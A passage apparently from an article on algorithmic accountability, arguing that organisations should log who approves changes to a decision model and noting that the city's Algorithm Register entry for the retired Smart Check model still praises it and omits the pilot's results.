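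Organisations should record who approved each change to a model and why. An auditor can then tell whether a group's error rate rose because the applicants changed or because somebody moved the cutoff. Leonelli suggests deciding in advance when an organisation may revise the rules behind its decisions, who can authorise this, and how affected people will hear about it.

The public record needs the same care. Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register lists its data sources, the steps of the staff review and the impact assessments. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. The entry lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as better than staff at selecting applications to investigate and as treating most groups more equally. It doesn't include the pilot's results.
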